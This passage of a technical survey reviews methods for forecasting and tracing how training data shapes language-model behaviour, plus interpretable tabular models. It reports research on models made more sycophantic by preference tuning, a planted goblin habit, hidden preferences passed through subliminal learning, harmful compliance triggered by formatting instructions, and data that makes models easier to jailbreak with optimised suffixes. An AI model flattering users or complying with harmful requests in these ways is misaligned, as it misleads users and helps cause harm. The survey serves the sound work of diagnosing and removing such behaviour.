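The prompt groups pointed to four narrower behaviours, which Bhalla and colleagues tested with 100 prompts each on Llama 3.1 8B. All four increased after DPO, and none of the interventions came close to undoing the increase:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that don't work, in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
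| Praise for the user in physics answers (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical elements of an odd fan-fiction genre (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The links appeared when users asked for resources on subjects such as discrimination in healthcare. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web addresses undid only about 15% of the increase, but this was the only one of the four reductions that was statistically significant. The increase is in the number of broken links, not their share of all links, so part of it comes from the model giving more links overall.

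After DPO, the model was more likely to praise people who sent physics prompts containing nonsense equations. DPO made little difference on a set of 15 general sycophancy tests. A developer relying on those tests would have missed the change, so a forecast can be a useful addition to them.

In the fan fiction pairs, the prompt asks for a story in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answer is the story, and the rejected answer is a refusal. Ai2 says Olmo becomes more willing to write such stories, but the paper's measurements are for Llama trained on Olmo's data.

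Removing the whole fan-fiction group before training didn't help: the score was 3.91, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. Removing the pairs linked to benchmark recognition didn't help either, as the model named 28% of benchmarks instead of 25%. Goodfire says its approach "hands you the specific clusters of examples responsible", but the retraining test contradicts that in these two cases. The forecasts were right about what would increase, but the flagged pairs weren't the main cause. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

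They also chose these behaviours as some of the most interesting results and don't report how many other forecasts were wrong. A developer therefore can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

### The planted goblins

To test the approach against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately gave a model a tendency to mention goblins, much like the one OpenAI had found in its own models. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning answers to include goblins. For about 5% of the preference prompts, they generated new pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Filtering out the relevant words, reward shaping, inoculation prompting and steering all reduced the tendency substantially.

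This experiment supports Goodfire's claim that its pipeline can fix a known problem, but not its claim that the pipeline can find one. The researchers knew about the goblins from the start and built a goblin direction from example answers with and without them. They don't report running the forecasting steps on the altered data to see whether goblins would appear near the top of the list.

Even a successful discovery test would need repeating with other behaviours and other ways of planting them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that learned the same planted behaviour from different versions of the training data. The behaviour was consistently harder to read from the models' activations when the researchers had regenerated the data with another procedure.

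### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) start from a trait that the developer names, such as flattery. The developer has the model answer the same questions with instructions to flatter and with instructions not to. A judge model discards answers that don't follow the instructions. The vector $v$ is the average activation over the flattering answers minus the average over the non-flattering ones.

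To screen a dataset of $n$ examples, the developer measures how far its answers lie along this direction compared with the answers the model would have given anyway:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - a_i') \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $a_i$ is the average activation over the dataset's answer and $a_i'$ is the average over the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the dataset's answers average 3.1 along the flattery direction and the model's own average 1.9, the score is 1.2. For a preference dataset, the rejected answer can take the place of the model's own. The same calculation gives each example a score, so people can review the highest-scoring ones first.

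A score of 1.2 means little on its own, because the vector may include a generic component that almost any dataset would increase. Anthropic dealt with this by comparing datasets whose effects were already known, but that requires training the same model on several datasets. The method suits a developer with a short list of traits to avoid, but it won't reveal other traits.

### Data2Behavior

Training on some datasets gives a model a preference that nobody can see in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, a model with a preference for pandas can generate examples that never mention them, and another model trained on those examples may develop the same preference. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict such effects, a task they call Data2Behavior.

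Their method runs every training example through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token, which gives one list of numbers $h$ for each layer. They then ask the model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", while adding this average to its activations $a$:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h.$$

The forecast is the share of answers that mention the animal, place or person in question. The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the data affects the model. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

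| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found no sign of any of these preferences in the data, so the panda and UK forecasts are impressive. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but missed almost the entire effect, and the New York forecast got the direction wrong. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, which suggests fine-tuning itself changed the answer.

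Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. A developer who hasn't trained the model can't know which value is best, and the choice can change the forecast a lot. In one test with four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 17.6% at $\alpha = 2$ and zero at $\alpha = 3$, where the model starts to produce nonsense.

The method takes less computing time than training does (449 seconds versus 2,519 in the panda case). But every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, and the researchers haven't tested mixtures of affected and normal data, which are closer to what a developer would have.

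### Forecasting changes in values

Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, tried to forecast changes in 265 values at once. They first measured these values in Olmo 3 7B after each stage of its training, using about 44,000 questions that each involve choosing between two values. Supervised instruction fine-tuning and DPO changed the values most, while reinforcement learning changed them little. The model became more cautious during supervised fine-tuning and less cautious during DPO, which supports Goodfire's finding on refusals, obtained with a different test.

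One forecasting method builds a direction for each value, measures how far a dataset would push the model along each direction, and ranks the values by predicted change. Across several models and datasets, most of these rankings matched the actual ones better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO, and ordinary text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. For a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings failed because the prompts looked like normal programming requests, but activations gave a moderately good forecast. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar results to using all of it.

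Much of this success came from one underlying change in how often the model refused, since many of the values rise and fall with refusals. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. The results show that the general direction of a dataset's effect is predictable to some extent, but they give less reason to trust a forecast about any particular value.

### Which methods need the behaviour named in advance

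| Method | What the developer must choose first | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive data debugging | No behaviour, but the SAE needs suitable features | Which feature groups will grow or shrink, and in which contexts |
| Persona vectors | A trait | A shift towards or away from that trait |
| Data2Behavior | Test questions that would reveal the behaviour | How often the behaviour will occur |
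| Value rankings | A list of values | Which values will rise or fall relative to the others |

Predictive data debugging is the only one of these methods that can reveal a behaviour nobody had thought of, as with the fan fiction. It builds on the SAE comparisons used to describe datasets, but it also checks the differences against what a model learns. Developers still have to name a problem to fix it, because filtering and reward shaping both need a way to score the trait. A developer who already knows which behaviour to look for can also wait until after training and rank the examples with a probe, as in Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*.

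It makes sense to use the SAE first to look for unexpected differences, then check the most worrying ones with persona vectors or targeted questions. A short training run on part of the data can test the predictions before the full run.

### How forecasts fail

A forecast based on the model's current features can miss an effect if the SAE lacks the right feature, or if training creates new features or combines existing ones. This may matter less for gentle preference training, which mostly strengthens things the model already does. Bhalla and colleagues had to add goblin mentions to the fine-tuning data as well, because the model otherwise mentioned goblins too rarely for their DPO settings to teach the habit. Longer or more aggressive training can change a model much more. Training on the Reagan data did, and nobody has shown that an SAE would have predicted the change.

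Examples also interact with one another and with what the model already does, but all these methods work largely by averaging over examples, which treats their effects as if they added up. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold text, its use of tables, emojis and other formatting often fell too. The MATS team found a clearer failure in a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the model was forecast to become safer. It became less safe because even the chosen answers were less safe than those it already gave. Comparing both answers with the model's own would help catch this.

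The strongest results apply only to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Bhalla and colleagues adapted their search to supervised fine-tuning data when they looked for more fan fiction, but they didn't test whether the search could predict the effects of that training. Goodfire lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as future work. Reinforcement learning will be harder because the model generates new answers as it trains, so there is no complete dataset to inspect beforehand. Developers would have to sample those answers during training and update the prediction as the model changes.

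## Tracing a model's behaviour back to training examples

A forecast made before training can miss things, so developers also start from something a trained model does and look for the training examples that led to it. Data attribution methods score each training example for its contribution to a chosen behaviour. Some need only the text, while others need the model's gradients or a log of the whole training run. The most direct way to check any of these methods is a retraining test.

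### What the scores estimate

Suppose a model names the wrong birthplace for a scientist, and a developer suspects one web page. The developer could delete the page, train again and see whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. For training example $i$, this leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta).$$

The query is a prompt and the answer under study, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}$ is the model's loss on that answer. Normal training produces the parameters $\theta$, and training without the example produces $\theta_{-i}$. A positive result means the answer becomes less likely without the example, so the example supported it.

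Measuring this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate it from a single trained model:

1. Assume that training has reached a minimum of the average loss over all $N$ examples. The average gradient there is zero.
2. Removing example $i$ takes away its share of that average, $g_i/N$, where $g_i$ is the example's own gradient. The rest no longer sums to zero, so the parameters will move.
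3. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A move of $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$. The parameters settle where this makes up for the missing share, so $H\Delta = g_i/N$ and $\Delta = H^{-1}g_i/N$.
4. The query gradient $q$ is the slope of the query's loss, so the move changes that loss by about $q^\top\Delta$.

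Together these steps give the formula that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses to study how models learn grammar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The factor $1/N$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Take a model with two parameters, a Hessian with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a query gradient of (1, 1):

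| Example | Gradient $g$ | Dot product $q^\top g$ | $H^{-1}g$ | Influence $q^\top H^{-1}g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The dot product ranks A first, but influence ranks B first. The loss has four times as much curvature along the first parameter, so the remaining examples keep that parameter closer to its original value when A is removed. With 1,000 training examples, the query's loss would rise by about 0.001 without A and 0.002 without B.

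Real language models do not meet the assumptions behind this calculation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case $H$ may have no usable inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes $H$ invertible, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes shift the score away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect is also unstable, because retraining in a different random order changes the model too. Removing one page may also change nothing if fifty others repeat its mistake.

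### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. The simplest remedy is to omit it and use only the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients. TracIn adds up these dot products over several checkpoints, weighting each one by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

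EK-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian but treats each layer separately. In a linear layer, each entry of the gradient for one token is an input activation multiplied by a slope at the layer's output. EK-FAC summarises the inputs in one small matrix, $A$, and the output slopes in another, $S$, and uses

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $A$ multiplies a whole copy of $S$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have two million between them. A computer has to invert only the two small matrices. Unlike its predecessor K-FAC, EK-FAC then makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated steepness in each direction. However, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers.

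TRAK shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which leaves a much shorter list of numbers but roughly preserves dot products. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested TRAK, one setting reduced gradients of 130 million numbers to 4,000. The score for example $i$ is

$$\phi_q^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

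where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the query and the example, and $\Phi$ is a table of the shortened gradients of all the training examples. The product $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian, and $p_i$ is the average probability the model gives to the example's tokens.

Other methods retrace the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing versions assume plain gradient descent, although most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's update according to its past gradients. They wrote a version that accounts for this and checked it by replaying runs with single examples left out of the step that used them.

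For GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Scores are therefore more trustworthy when the fine-tuning run used a low learning rate.

### The retraining test

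Replaying a run without one example measures that example's effect, but developers usually want to know about a set of examples. A retraining test for a set has four steps:

1. Choose the test prompts and the measure of behaviour before ranking anything, and keep these prompts separate from the ones that produce the ranking.
2. Remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain from the last checkpoint that hadn't seen the dataset. Repeat this with sets of several sizes.
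3. Retrain with the same number of random examples removed, and again with nothing removed. Use several random seeds if the budget allows.
4. Compare the changes in behaviour, and check that the model hasn't lost other abilities.

If the behaviour falls much further than it does under random removal, the removed set contributed to it, though some examples in the set may be irrelevant. If it doesn't fall, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining examples may have the same effect as the removed ones.

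*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a small test that removes the top 20, 50 or 100 examples flagged for each of four texts and retrains the model from scratch. The largest set is 0.6% of the training data. Retraining for thousands of queries is impractical, so the main evaluation uses a proxy that needs less compute, called the tail-patch score. It measures how much more likely a text becomes after the finished model is trained a little more on the flagged examples. The effect of this extra training may differ from the effect of leaving the examples out from the start.

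### Tests with a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues first trained GPT-2-style models on a full corpus and on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus had learned that construction or fact, they then checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. To isolate the construction or fact, they scored each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself", and took the difference between the two scores.

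With 5.6 billion training tokens, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right construction for sentences like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives like "himself", and the best figure for facts was 35%. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, a relative of TRAK, did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. However, BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, got the reflexives completely right. It did worse on facts, partly because subtracting the wrong answer left it matching little more than the right answer's name.

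The low figure for facts may not be due entirely to the method. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may learn to answer "France" partly from how often France appears in its training data. Removing the sentences that supported each fact lowered accuracy on well-covered facts by only three to four percentage points, so the models could often answer correctly without those sentences.

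Yu and colleagues' Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), from October 2026, avoids this uncertainty by using copies of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on invented facts that exist nowhere else. In one task, each made-up function always returns the same made-up value. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues according to a single property, such as whether a bag is torn. The test questions use wording that the relevant documents don't contain. If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$.

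On the function task, when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents instead of one, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods never reached 0.35. When Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which are lines that copy the question's wording but describe a different function, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's also fell. On the rule task, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

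BM25 did well throughout, but the benchmark suits it. The function's invented name appears in the question and in every relevant document, so BM25 can find those documents by matching that one word.

Recall also measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. When a model learns the same fact from 50 documents, removing one may change nothing, so a method could estimate the leave-one-out effect correctly and still give all 50 a low score. CATT measures whether a tool finds the documents from which the model learned a fact, and finding them is probably what most users want.

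### Changing the loss and scoring the top tokens

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens state the fact, but the score averages over all of them. The model has also learned to predict those few tokens confidently, which makes their gradients tiny. For a token with probability $p$,

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

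The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. The right side is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, which compares the token's probability with that of all other tokens combined. For an answer token with $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01, so the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For a filler word with $p = 0.2$, the factor is 0.8. The ordinary loss therefore gives the filler word 80 times as much weight relative to the answer as the log-odds loss does. A tiny gradient means that the model has little left to learn from a token, but it may already have learned a lot from it.

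The remedy is to use log-odds gradients and to average only the highest token scores in each document, such as the top ten. Yu and colleagues tested this with plain dot products on the function task, using 50 documents per fact plus distractors. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with top-token scoring alone, 0.35 with log-odds gradients alone and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

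They also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing TRAK's top documents lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the ordinary loss and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both the new loss and top-token scoring. Top-token scoring changed the results by at most six points here, and in a real corpus nobody knows how many tokens to keep, so the new loss is the safer change to adopt.

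### Similar format and similar content

People often take high gradient similarity between two examples as a sign that they teach the same skill. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including True/False, a choice of four letters, and JSON. The resulting 35 datasets let the researchers vary either the task or the format while keeping the other fixed.

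After correcting for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of answer, and about zero for the same questions with different kinds of answer. This pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

The same bias appears in data that other researchers have selected. LESS picks fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. When the target task was multiple-choice, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the examples LESS picked as in the pool it picked from.

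Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training examples in the right format may improve a benchmark score, so the similarity can still be a fair estimate of influence, though it isn't evidence of related content. They did not test whether a Hessian correction such as EK-FAC's would reduce the effect. A sensible precaution is to subtract the score for a second query with the same format and a different answer, much as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their sentence pairs.

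Results also depend heavily on the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, separate embedding models or word overlap. The paper tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. Among the other pairings, only those of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65%.

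Schoenegger and Roth recommend using two methods of the same kind when one that needs little compute makes a shortlist for one that needs more. Even this may not be safe, because plain and Hessian-adjusted gradients predicted each other's selections well, yet the correlation between their full rankings was close to zero. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a consistently reversed ranking also counts as predictable. For some queries, the examples that the first method ranks highest might be the ones the second ranks lowest. Schoenegger and Roth measured only agreement between methods, so their results don't show which method is more accurate.

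### Ranking preference data with a probe

Goodfire tested attribution on a problem that arose by accident. After preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. It refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words". The checkpoint from before preference tuning refused both versions.

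The method compares two kinds of difference, using activations from that earlier checkpoint:

1. For a prompt on which the two checkpoints behave differently, average the activations over each response and subtract the earlier checkpoint's average from the later one's.
2. Average these differences over 150 such prompts. The result is the probe, a direction that represents the new behaviour.
3. For each training pair, subtract the average activation over the rejected answer from that over the chosen answer.
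4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly crude or sexual requests, often with detailed instructions on style, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, retrained the model and tested it on 120 other prompts from real users:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
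|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four suspect models | 84% |

Goodfire also ranked the same pairs with an adapted version of LESS and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The probe did better than both when Goodfire removed or swapped 30,000 pairs, but both other methods did better at the smallest number of removals. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on a maths test, and both removing and swapping pairs made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

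Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million responses to generate and score. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the language-model judge didn't require them, so it may well be the cheapest option for a single investigation.

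### Tracing a loss of safety with gradients

Gradients may still be the better tool when the responsible examples look harmless. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for the examples in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data that make models easier to attack. They used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computed gradients only in its last four layers. This let them process all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of a large set of unsafe responses, then trained three other models on the rest. The table shows how often an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request succeeded:

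| Model | Full dataset | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also beat random removal, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. This is good evidence that the removed fifth contains something harmful to safety, but it doesn't identify what. In some parts of the data, arithmetic story problems and failed runs of Python code were more common among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues present these patterns only as suggestions. Because answer format strongly affects gradients, some examples may have been removed only because they are written like the unsafe responses.

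### When no small set is responsible

Attribution assumes that some examples matter much more than others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this seems to be false. The researchers measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Preference tuning on Dolci raised the rate from 12% to 32%, yet they found no example of this behaviour in the dataset. They ranked the preference pairs with Goodfire's probe method, but removing as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 had little effect.

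The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objecting user. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a model trained with every pair reversed. In 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

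Each pair seems to slightly reflect the difference between the two models that wrote its answers, and these small effects add up. Ranking individual examples can't isolate such a cause, but a developer who knows which model wrote each answer can compare the models. Removing all the data from certain models also gave the largest improvement in Goodfire's experiment.

### Choosing a method

The first thing to settle is the claim, because some claims need much less evidence than others:

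| Claim | Access needed | How to rank | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text may be where the answer came from | A searchable corpus | Exact or word matching | Read the matches |
| These documents taught the model a fact | Training data and weights | BM25, then EK-FAC or TRAK with the log-odds loss | Remove them and retrain |
| These preference pairs caused a behaviour | The pairs and the checkpoints before and after tuning | A probe or a language-model judge | Remove or swap them and retrain |
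| One source or model caused a behaviour | A record of where each example came from | Compare sources by their share of high-ranking examples, or test the models that wrote them | Retrain without that source |
| One example changed the loss by this much | The full training log and checkpoints | A method that retraces the run with the right optimizer | Replay the run without it |

For the first claim, OLMoTrace's exact matches may be enough, or similar passages like those that the interpretable language model Steerling-8B retrieves.

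With access and the claim settled, a developer can work up from the cheapest method:

1. Run BM25. It takes little computing, and if it finds the same documents as an expensive method, there may be no need for the expensive one.
2. If the behaviour has no distinctive words, try a probe or a language-model judge on a sample of the data and read the top results.
3. Use gradients if the cause may be invisible in the text or if the claim is about the size of an effect. Score a contrasting query in the same format as a control.
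4. Reserve enough of the budget for at least three training runs: one without the flagged examples, one without a random set of the same size, and one on the full dataset.

Software has made the third step more practical. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a library that supports TracIn, LESS, EK-FAC and the AdamW method, among others. It collects gradients while a developer's existing training code runs, and averages 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing library. It can handle models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, but the team checked the accuracy of its scores only on models with up to 7 billion, by repeating short training runs with each of 50 examples left out in turn. For models trained on tabular data, *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) traces influential rows back through the processing steps that produced them, since the fault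 may lie in the code that prepared the data.

A developer may instead want to use attribution to choose data for the next model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a past model aren't necessarily the best ones for training the next. Attribution is useful for this purpose if a model trained on the data it selects outperforms one trained on data that a simpler method selects with the same compute.

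If retraining the full model is too expensive, a developer can test the ranking on a smaller model or a shorter run. The result supports a claim about that smaller model or shorter run, but it doesn't confirm that the flagged examples affected the full model's behaviour.

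## Building interpretable models for tabular data

With tabular data, developers can often build a model that people can read to see how it arrived at a prediction. Tracing the prediction back to training examples doesn't show this. A table has one row for each case, such as a patient, and one column, or feature, for each thing recorded about it, such as age. The columns already have names that people understand, so the parts of the model can use the same names. The main worry is that such models may be less accurate.

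### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions partly because post-hoc explanations are flawed. Such an explanation can't match an opaque model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge or doctor may be unable to tell which cases those are.

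An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misrepresent how the model makes them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so including race might improve a linear approximation of COMPAS even if COMPAS never uses race.

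Opaque models cause practical problems as well. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of these inputs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin says that complicated models are usually little more accurate than simple ones when the features are meaningful. Interpretable models may even end up more accurate, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

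She suggests that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Where an opaque model is clearly more accurate, insisting on an interpretable one could mean more missed diagnoses. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her examples come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often has meaningful columns. She acknowledges that opaque models are quicker to build when the data is clean, and that they show how much accuracy is achievable. She also accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of computing, and more expertise than many organisations have.

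Her argument is strongest against treating a post-hoc explanation as the model's actual reasons, and less convincing as a general case against opaque models. Even her proposed ban applies only when an interpretable model is equally accurate, which someone has to measure for each problem.

### Explainable boosting machines

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version, which computes

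$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. For a yes-or-no outcome, $s$ is the log-odds, which the model converts to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) added the pairs because models with only single-feature curves were significantly less accurate than more complex ones.

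The program fits an EBM by cycling through the features:

1. It divides each numeric feature into bins, such as narrow ranges of age, and sets every curve to zero.
2. It fits a small decision tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
3. It does the same for the next feature with the updated errors. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it keeps going until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.
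4. It looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors and adds the strongest pairs, which people can view as heat maps.
5. It repeats the process on random samples of the data and averages the curves. The variation between samples gives error bars.
6. It shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjusts the constant to compensate.

Each tree in steps 2 and 3 uses only one feature, so the program can add thousands of trees for the same feature into a single curve with one number per bin. Ordinary boosted trees can't be simplified this way because each tree mixes several features.

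*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) gives the running time of such boosting methods as proportional to $Bnp\log n$ for $B$ rounds, $n$ rows and $p$ features, so doubling the number of features doubles the running time. The number of possible feature pairs grows faster, from 1,035 for 46 features to nearly 8 million for 4,000.

### The pneumonia case

Suppose an invented model predicts the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. It starts from log-odds of −2.0, adds 0.9 for one patient's age and subtracts 0.4 for their asthma:

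$$-2.0 + 0.9 - 0.4 = -1.5, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 18\%.$$

Without the asthma term, the log-odds are −1.1 and the risk is 25%. The explanation is exact but it should worry a doctor because asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia.

Real models have learned the same pattern. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes how a rule-based system learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatic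 patients the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model that uses straight lines instead of curves. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. They chose logistic regression anyway because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned.

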